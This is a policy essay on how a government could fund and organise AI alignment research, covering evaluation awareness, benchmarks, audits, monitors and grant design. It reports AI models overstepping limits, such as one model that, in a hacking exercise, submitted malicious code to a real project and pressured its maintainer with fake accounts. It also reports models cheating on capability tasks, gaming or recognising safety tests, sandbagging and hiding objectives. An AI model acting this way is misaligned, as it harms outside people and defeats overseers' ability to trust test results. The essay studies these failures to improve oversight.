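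| Sign of readiness | Alignment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would together solve the whole | Partly. Lists exist, but nobody can show that they are complete |
| They can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing will buy | No |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | True of testing and monitoring, but not of theory |
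| Several approaches can go ahead at once | Yes, though many rely on the same kinds of test |
| Experiments give quick results | Yes, but the results can mislead |
| Well-informed companies and governments act as if the problem is ready | Not yet |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published one of the lists, *Our priority research areas*, which sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. It breaks these into questions for different disciplines, some much more detailed than others, and invites proposals on problems it has not listed. This is sensible for a research fund, but an engineer could not use it as a plan, because researchers might answer every question and still not have an aligned model.

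If experts would not know how to spend a much larger budget, Levin and Maas count that as evidence against readiness. A similar doubt led Representative Obernolte to withdraw his amendment for the main American testing office.

The six signs are less reliable than they look. In a footnote, Levin and Maas write that DARPA misjudged its position when it started Strategic Computing in 1983. But the programme had a detailed plan, estimates of computing power and many parallel approaches, so it would have shown at least three of the six signs. It lacked a method of machine vision that anyone knew would work, and a confident plan can make such a gap hard to notice.

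Levin and Maas also say that a problem may never have a runway, because one cheap discovery solves it suddenly. If alignment is like that, a large programme would help mainly by paying more people to look for the discovery.

### Missing foundations or ordinary engineering?

People who think a large programme would be premature point out that the field lacks foundations, above all a theory that connects good results in training with good behaviour elsewhere. A funder with a billion dollars and a deadline would still have to measure something, so it would probably reward whatever was easiest to measure. Researchers would compete to improve on those measures, and the field could grow quickly without getting closer to its aim.

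Others reply that parts of the problem are now engineering. Developers know how to isolate a test environment, record what an AI agent does and have another model review its actions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer could write a "safety case", an argument that a risk is acceptably low, which outsiders can assess. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Either argument can work without anyone knowing the model's goals.

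The two sides are mostly discussing different halves of UK AISI's list. One half is about preventing a model from carrying out a dangerous action, which resembles computer security, where engineers already have methods they can improve. The other half is about designing a model that never attempts such an action, and this work still lacks foundations.

How long the engineering can substitute for the science remains in dispute. An argument that a model is incapable of harm gets weaker as models improve. Safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A programme that paid only for safeguards might therefore have to rebuild them for each new generation of models.

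### Models that recognise a test

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish what it will do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such alignment tests as "still nascent". They are difficult partly because a model can recognise that it is being tested, which is known as test awareness.

Test awareness is hard to measure because a model may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that UK AISI asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, after they had finished a task, whether it had been a test. The older version detected tests 12.5 per cent of the time and the newer one 45.5 per cent. But the newer version mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for the older one. A tester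 who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within months.

There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When experimenters added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the model's rate of covert actions changed.

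The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

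Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking the model about its judgement would therefore have produced a reassuring answer that did not predict its conduct.

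The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and no other model in more than 8 per cent. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be taking an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests.

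A model that recognises an artificial setting could also look worse than it is, because it may do things there that it would avoid on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This is only a partial excuse, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also wrongly described the people it was attacking as simulated.

Capability tests have run into a related problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of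 these figures robust.

By November METR had built harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks. Capability testers can recover by building harder tasks because recognising a test does not by itself help a model solve a hard problem, whereas recognising an alignment test may be enough to pass it.

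A falling rate of detected misconduct is a poor target for an alignment programme. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

David Parnas objected in 1985 that nobody could test the missile shield's software realistically before a war. AI developers can observe and repair real failures because people use their models every day, but ordinary use still reveals little about rare and serious failures. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence). At a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily.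 The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is in doubt.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. This is good evidence about those models in those tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that look less like a test. The timing of a test also limits what it can detect. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

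### Safety scores that measure capability

If a model gets a better safety score because it has become better at recognising tests, the score is partly measuring capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a version of this problem in much simpler tests. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They began with 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that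 they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
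| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore expect to improve its scores on the first three benchmarks just by training a larger model. On the last two, more capable models tended to do worse. Scores on tests of what a model knows about good behaviour seem more likely to rise with general capability than scores on tests of how it behaves, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation for each test.

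The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly with a stated confidence of 90 per cent on each, while another answers 60 per cent correctly with a stated confidence of 60 per cent on each. Both have zero calibration error. But many researchers use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The more accurate model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the other scores 0.24. Across the language models in the study, the correlation with accuracy was more than 0.95 for results on the Brier score and only 0.20 for calibration error.

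The study's results call for some caution because its models date from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very small to fairly large. Such a wide range usually produces higher correlations than a comparison among frontier models would. A benchmark that tracks capability may also measure something that matters, since people benefit if a better model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But companies already pay for that kind of improvement, so a public programme would add little by rewarding it. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

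Later work has not removed the difficulty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. It recommends that designers state what a benchmark cannot measure, express results as probabilities and show how a score relates to real-world harm. UK AISI's scenarios do test conduct, and in two model families the more capable versions attacked more often, so better scores did not simply reflect greater capability. But if models can tell they are being tested, capability could again be mistaken for safety, in a way that a correlation with reasoning tests might miss.

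### Finding a planted objective

An auditing experiment has a known right answer, which most alignment tests lack. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to admit to this objective. One flaw was a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate in them. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

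Later results were less encouraging. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the same objective in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when researchers combined many investigations. That December UK AISI published a trial of ten ways to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Training a model on one correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, causing false alarms.

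Passing such an audit would show that a method can find planted faults, but not whether it can find accidental ones as easily. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors find three quarters of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm. If accidental objectives are equally easy to find, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.85). If auditors would find only a fifth of accidental objectives, the same result lowers it only to about 17 per cent (0.16 ÷ 0.96).

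Researchers could narrow this gap by planting faults in several ways and checking whether a method that works on some also works on the others. They could not close it, because nobody has a collection of confirmed natural objectives for comparison.

### Proofs about software

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the 20 person-years that experts spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

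A proof holds for every input the theorem covers, including inputs nobody thought to try, and a model cannot change the result by recognising a test. But it establishes only what the theorem states. One of the new proofs, about a library for RISC-V processors, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it does not show that the test programs give the right answer.

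A government could ask for proofs, by a fixed date, that a thousand important programs have specified properties. That goal would be almost as easy to check as a Moon landing, and the method already works. But this would mainly secure software, and would help alignment only indirectly, by making it harder for a misbehaving model to break into other computers or out of a test environment.

It would have done little to stop Mythos 5, because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the attack relied partly on pressuring a person to accept bad code. To prove that a model itself is aligned, somebody would have to define unacceptable conduct mathematically for every setting where people use the model. The gatekeeper in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme faces the same difficulty.

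### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research might avoid the problem of test awareness by examining a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. For years the field's most ambitious aim was to explain fully how a network works. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that aim towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that a full explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

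A full explanation of how a model works would make a poor programme goal even if it were feasible, because nobody has defined how complete it would have to be. Detecting a particular internal state is easier to score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector, trained on the internal activity of six models, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Given one prompt of each kind, the detector at the best layer of each model would order them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The signal is real but far too weak for a safety guarantee, and the detector may partly have learned how test prompts are written.

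Anthropic studies its own models using internal readings, which connected test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

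Measuring that missing number could be a good goal. Researchers would suppress the internal signal for test awareness, repeat the test and report how much the rate of misconduct changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work showing that altering the signal changes behaviour, though the size and direction of the change vary between models. A large increase in misconduct would show that the original score had understated it. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong signal.

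Passing a test on labelled examples of misconduct would show that a monitor can detect those kinds of misconduct in the model tested. The monitor might still miss a new kind, or stop working after further training. METR praised OpenAI for not training its model against the written reasoning that its monitors read, because this could teach the model to hide its intentions. Training against an internal monitor carries the same danger.

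### Which goals suit which kind of programme

Auditing models for planted faults is the best candidate for a contest. The organisers know what they planted, so their scores would be hard to dispute, as with DARPA's planted software flaws. They could keep entry affordable by supplying the models and the computing. The weakness is that planted faults may not represent natural ones. To help with this, organisers should use new faults in every round and plant them by several methods. They should also include some normal models, so that teams lose points for false alarms. The contest could reward teams for removing a fault too. Since the organisers would know what triggers it, they could test the repaired model with triggers the team had never seen. This would expose some superficial repairs of the kind that automatic checks missed in DARPA's contest.

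Software proofs suit staged engineering, because the method works and the remaining job is to extend it to more programs and stronger properties. Each stage could have a list of programs and theorems, and people who did not write the proofs should approve the theorems beforehand so that nobody can pass by proving something trivial. Secure test environments and monitors also suit staged engineering, but the tests for each stage would have to include attacks by outside teams. They would also have to be repeated on every new generation of models, because a monitor that passed in 2026 might be useless against a model trained in 2027.

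Most of the remaining work is best done as open-ended research. It includes developing a theory of when good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, finding ways to train models that do not attempt harmful actions, and explaining more deeply how networks work. Nobody can set credible deadlines for this work. Anthropic's decision to concentrate on work that produces results within 18 months makes public money more useful for the longer questions, since a company has less reason to wait for answers. But the decision is also a warning that a well-equipped team found the most ambitious of these questions very hard.

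Experiments on suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested fall between research and engineering. The procedure is clear enough for a funder to order it now, but nobody knows how to confirm that researchers have found the right signal to suppress. Until somebody does, funders should treat a good score as provisional in any contest or stage gate that depends on a model's conduct.

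## How a public alignment programme could be organised

Open-ended research, staged engineering and contests need different kinds of management, so a public alignment programme that funds all three can't choose all its projects in the same way.

### Who chooses the projects

Most public science money goes through peer review, in which outside experts score each proposal and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones. This makes favouritism harder, but averaging the scores counts against a proposal that half the panel admires and the other half thinks is wrong. In a central laboratory such as Los Alamos, one director makes the decisions. The director can make everybody's work fit together, but this risks committing much of the field to one person's ideas. The ARPA model divides the decisions among several temporary managers, who can overrule the reviewers.

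The best evidence on the ARPA model comes from ARPA-E, an energy research agency that the US government founded in 2009 and modelled on DARPA. Goldstein and Kearney found that its managers tended to fund proposals that divided expert reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Willingness to fund such proposals would be useful in alignment, where researchers disagree about which approaches make sense.

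In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than a thousand other young clean-technology companies. After adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment, they found that the ARPA-E startups later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. Startups funded by one of the Energy Department's traditional offices had no such advantage. But the ARPA-E startups were no more likely than similar companies to survive, go public or find a buyer. The study could easily have missed a real difference, because it included only 25 ARPA-E startups.

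The doubled patent rate may be due to how ARPA-E's managers chose companies, rather than to their management making the companies more inventive. The managers rely heavily on their own judgement and may have picked companies that would have patented a lot anyway. Either skill would be useful to a funder. The choice of measure is a bigger problem for alignment, because ARPA-E celebrates patents and its managers can encourage companies to file them. An alignment manager who needed a similar number to show success might encourage higher scores on weak benchmarks.

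Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that there was no evidence the ARPA model would work well as a fund for general science. The model suits alignment work with a definite target, such as a better monitor for AI agents, more than it suits theory, for which peer review is probably safer. The main objection is that one manager with poor judgement can waste a whole budget. At DARPA, successive managers kept changing Strategic Computing's plans. A programme could limit the damage by appointing several managers with overlapping terms and having somebody else test the results.

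### Betting on teams

The National Science Foundation is trying a fourth arrangement, X-Labs, which it announced in May 2026. The programme will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. Adam Russell, who runs it, told the newsletter Statecraft in an interview that he wants to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects", and to give each team a first phase that moves sceptics "from disbelief to doubt" (*A New Model for Science Funding*, Ruiz, 2026).

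That first phase lasts nine months and pays each team up to $1.5 million, according to R&D World. Teams that pass receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, then face another decision on whether to continue for a similar period. These are stage gates, and the small first payment lets NSF try more teams than it could afford to fund fully.

NSF had not written the criteria for passing the first gate when applications were nearly due in July. This is a weakness because a funder that sets the criteria after meeting the teams can fit them to its favourites, though staff could defend the delay on the grounds that it is hard to write a test for research nobody has proposed yet. An alignment programme could instead agree a separate test with each team and an outside reviewer in the first month, and then refuse to change it.

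X-Labs, whose first topics are scientific instruments and quantum systems, bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior positions on its teams. In alignment, the same rule would exclude many of the people who could lead a team.

X-Labs has no results yet because its first phase is due to start this month. It arrived while NSF's ordinary funding was shrinking. R&D World reported that the agency made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 financial year, down from 11,000 the year before. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that Congress meant the part of NSF that runs X-Labs to supplement the agency's core research funding, not replace it. An alignment programme should come with the same condition, since it would recruit from the university groups that ordinary grants support.

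### Open calls or specified ones

A funder can specify what it wants or ask researchers for ideas. The US Air Force did both at once, creating a good quasi-experiment. Its research grants for small businesses had always gone to companies that answered narrow requests, such as one to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

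*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied to either kind of competition between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these grants. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and their scores determined its rank. Companies just above the cutoff for an award should be very similar to those just below it, so a sudden difference in their later results is good evidence of the award's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

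| Later result | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military contract outside the grant programme | About 17% | +11 percentage points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points | No gain |
| A patent | About 11% | +9 points | No gain |
| A highly original patent | About 4% | +7 points | No gain |

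Specified awards raised a company's chance of winning another grant from the same programme, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). This finding is some of the best evidence available on how a funder can entrench its own contractors, and it is more direct than the evidence on missile defence. Officials had long complained about "SBIR mills", companies that relied on these grants and rarely produced anything the armed forces used. An alignment programme that issued narrow calls for proposals every year could also produce applicants who specialise in winning its grants.

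The open competition attracted younger companies, including the weapons maker Anduril, so differences between the applicants might explain why open awards did better. Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* describes one test, which compared 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of competition. Open awards still did much better. Among the specified topics, those defined more loosely also led to more patenting.

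The Small Business Technology Council's *SBTC Comments on AFWERX Working Paper and AF Ventures Year in Review* (2022) objected that an early draft did not compare the open awards with the traditional programme, but the later version does so directly. A better objection is that patents and investment are the wrong way to judge a specified project, because somebody who finds a good replacement for silver paint has done what the Air Force asked, even if no investor cares. But specified awards did not lead to more military contracts either, which this objection does not easily explain. Rathje, a co-author, worked for the Air Force, though the method leaves little room to favour either side.

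How far this applies to alignment depends on why open calls worked. Howell and colleagues think companies brought the Air Force commercial technology it had not known about, and then invested more because a large customer might buy it. That could happen with monitoring software or secure test environments, which AI companies and governments both need, but a mathematician with a theory of generalisation has no such customer. Specified calls are also still needed when two pieces of work have to fit together. The Air Force aims to put 80 per cent of this money into open topics, but there is no evidence that the same split would be right for alignment.

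### Access to models and computing

An open call is of limited use if the winners can't study the models that matter. The most basic form of access lets a researcher send questions to a model and read its answers. Interpretability work needs more, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. An auditor may also need training data, as Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective showed. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that answers alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

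Companies mostly offer the cheaper kinds of support. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its models. By comparison, the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge each spent about $50,000 on models and computing in six days. Amazon's credits for Britain's alignment fund are more substantial, but they pay for computing and don't give researchers access to the internals of any frontier model.

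Government testers get better terms than university researchers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American testing office access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary and don't cover university groups. Companies' ordinary terms of service can also forbid tests that safety researchers want to run. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith.

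Companies have good reason not to hand over a model's weights, since anyone who steals them has the model. Researchers could instead send their code to a secure computer at the company or in a government data centre, run it on the model there and take away only the results. This is slower than having a copy, and the company would see what they were working on, though a contract could restrict who at the company may look. The contract should also state which models researchers can study, how soon after training they can start, and what happens when the company objects to a finding. A reasonable rule would give the company 30 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets, but no power over the conclusions.

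A company that does not need the programme's money can still refuse it access. A law could require access for research, much as the SAFE AI Act would for government evaluators. Without such a law, the programme would depend on the goodwill of the companies it studies. It should at least pay for its own computing, so that a company can't end a project by withdrawing credits. If a suitable chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $60 million a year would rent about 3,400 of them year-round. That is enough for serious experiments on existing models, though not for training a frontier model.

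### When companies pay for their own examiners

OpenAI helps pay for Britain's alignment fund, and regulators may one day judge the company with methods developed through that fund. Even if OpenAI has no say in which projects get funded, a researcher who hopes for another grant or a job at the company may avoid a project that would embarrass it.

A funder's choice of judges can create the appearance of a conflict of interest, as a recent American case shows. NSF is contributing $17.25 million to Moonshots, an AI research competition run by the Laude Institute, which a technology investor founded. The first round gave teams $250,000 each to prepare for awards of $10 million. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counted 13 academics on the selection committee who could plausibly have applied, and found that eight were on winning teams. The committee also included senior figures from Google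 and Microsoft.

Bak-Coleman is a strong critic of the project, and a seat on the committee does not prove that anyone voted for their own team. In a small field, the best judges may also be the best applicants, but a public programme could ban people from applying in a round they judge. Bak-Coleman's other worry, "industrial selection", is harder to deal with, because a company can help to choose researchers whose honest interests already suit it, without corrupting anyone.

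Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce. If every reviewer and grant holder published their shares, consulting fees and job offers, outsiders could look for patterns. Disclosure would not prevent conflicts of interest, however, and nearly everybody in alignment would have something to declare. An independent test authority would go further. Researchers with company money could still propose methods, but the authority would decide whether they worked. The recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing office show that such a body also needs protection from the government.

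A levy would raise money from industry without letting companies choose what it funds. Each large AI company would pay in proportion to a measure such as its spending on computing. If the companies together spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million a year.

American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews of new medicines since 1992, and their fees now cover most of the cost. Reviews became faster, as the companies wanted. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, including deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. A levy on AI companies should therefore have a rate fixed in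 law, with no performance targets for the companies to negotiate.

The companies might reply that they already pay for safety research and would cut it to cover the levy, and some probably would. A partial credit for money they give to outside researchers could reduce the problem, if the companies did not choose the recipients.

### What to publish

Training from human feedback is the standard example of alignment work that made AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach an AI system goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better, then trained a second program to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

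Five years later Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November, and its popularity set off a race among technology companies. Critics therefore think the research did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Christiano argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, and that alignment researchers needed the method to study harder problems. Both views may be partly right. A model that follows instructions is more useful and, in ordinary use, better behaved, so the research could not have succeeded without causing much of this spillover.

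Open publication would still be the right default for most of a public programme. Other groups can check published work, and companies can adopt it without negotiating a licence. The wartime patent orders and the X-ray laser are both examples of the harm secrecy can do.

The programme should withhold test questions and the exact signs a monitor is designed to detect until it has replaced them, because published text can end up in the training data of the next models. Before publication, it should also review any results that could make models much more capable.

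Reviewing papers for risks before publication can be awkward, as it was in biology. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended removing details from two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. It reversed its recommendation in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, and both were published by June. In AI, a six-month delay could make a useful safety method obsolete. A review panel could have 30 days to object, and if it did not, the paper could be published.

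Closed work makes sense for experiments that train a model to be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a government could reduce the risks of a secret project to build artificial general intelligence. Several of its proposals would also suit a much smaller closed laboratory. Staff who thought an experiment unsafe could object through a formal dissent channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous, and their complaints would have to be resolved, not just recorded. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing those risks did not assess their own work. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could block the training of a new model.

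Woodruff's corrections at Livermore got no further than his own director. A board with legal powers would have given him somewhere else to send them, though a board can also be captured or give way to a president who wants results.

### Five doublings in eighteen months

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held while a government spent 18 months passing a law, hiring staff and making its first awards, the length would double five times, a 32-fold increase. The longest tasks that public models complete with a 50% success rate would grow from 27 hours of skilled human work to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

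Eighteen months is not unusually slow. NSF asked for ideas for X-Labs in December 2025, and its first large awards can't begin before about September 2027, 21 months later. If METR's trend continued, a five-year grant would cover nearly 17 doublings, an increase of about 100,000-fold. This is not a forecast, because the trend could slow and METR's tasks are easier to check than most alignment work. Even so, it isn't useful for a researcher to promise in 2027 to run a particular experiment on a particular kind of model in 2031.

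Not all grants need to be short. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years and tolerates early failure, with similar scientists who had ordinary NIH grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate. An alignment programme could copy this by paying good researchers' salaries for five years and deciding every six to nine months which of their experiments and computing to fund. Researchers could then change direction without losing their jobs.

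AI systems may also do much of the research themselves, which makes the case for a large new workforce weaker than it was for Apollo. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to rely on this. The gain depends heavily on how much work people still have to do. If AI makes 80 per cent of a project 32 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project takes

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 32 = 0.225

of the original time, so it goes only about 4.4 times faster. If half of the work stays with people, the project goes less than twice as fast.

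Checking is likely to be a large part of the work left for people. Reviewing 1,000 patches a month would take four or five full-time reviewers, working at the speed of those who reviewed patches from DARPA's cyber contest. Judging an argument about a model's motives is harder than judging a patch. A programme starting now should therefore hire fewer people to run routine experiments and more who can choose questions and find mistakes in answers.

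Automated researchers also pose a risk that human staff do not, because a misaligned model could sabotage the work meant to detect it or copy a blind spot into every project it helps with. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board set limits on what automated researchers may do, with closer oversight as they speed up the work. Having models from different companies check each other would help, unless they share the same weakness.

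### An illustrative programme

If a government committed $300 million a year for four years, it would be spending several times what the main public schemes spend now, but little enough that managers would not have to fund weak projects just to use up the money. Existing agencies would make the first awards within three months, while the government recruited permanent staff.

| Part of the programme | Per year | Who decides |
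|---|---|---|
| Theory and other open-ended research | $80 million | Peer reviewers |
| Managed projects on monitors, secure test environments and control | $70 million | Six temporary managers |
| Computing and secure access to models | $60 million | A small technical office |
| Independent test authority | $45 million | Its own director, on a fixed six-year term |
| Reserve for new problems | $30 million | The board |
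| Contests and software proofs | $15 million | The test authority sets the tasks |

These proportions are a judgement, since no study shows what they should be. The test authority's share is large because the value of everything else depends on its work. A levy could fund the authority, and taxes could fund the rest.

For the managed projects, the programme would hold an open call each year and give 40 teams up to $500,000 each for nine months, costing $20 million. The best ten would then receive $5 million each for another year, using the remaining $50 million. A team that wanted a third stage would have to compete with the next year's teams for one of the ten places. In the first year, no team would have reached the second stage yet, so the unspent money would go back to the treasury.

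If a team is building a monitor to spot sabotage by AI agents, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would be too lenient a target for the first gate when sabotage is rare. If one action in 10,000 is sabotage, a million actions contain 100 cases. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of sabotage and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest actions would catch 90 of those cases and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. People would soon start ignoring it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones, few enough for somebody to check.

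The gate should therefore require the lower rate. Before the team started, the test authority would publish that threshold and half of the kinds of sabotage it planned to use, and keep the other half secret. At the end it would run the monitor on about 30,000 honest actions. If there were no false alarms, the true rate would probably be below 0.01 per cent (3 ÷ 30,000). An outside team would also try to get past the monitor. A pass would last for six months or until the next generation of frontier models, whichever came first.

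Three reviewers would score each proposal separately. They could not apply in the same round or hold shares in an AI company. People working for an AI company could give written advice but not a score. These rules would exclude many of the best-informed people, so the programme would need to pay well for reviewers from other countries and from neighbouring fields such as computer security and statistics. A manager could overrule the scores but would have to publish the reason.

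For the open-ended grants, the programme could choose by lottery among proposals close to the cutoff. If it funded 30 out of 60 such proposals at random, it could later compare the two groups to learn whether its money had made a difference. With 60 proposals from a single year, it could detect only a large effect, but data from four years of lotteries would be more informative than most of the evidence from the older crash programmes.

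The programme also needs rules for stopping work. The board would close a managed project that failed its gate, with no appeal to the manager who chose it. It would end a whole line of research if the same kind of attack defeated its methods in two successive generations of models and nobody had a new idea for a defence. Any member of staff could halt an experiment for three days if it seemed dangerous, and only the board could restart it.

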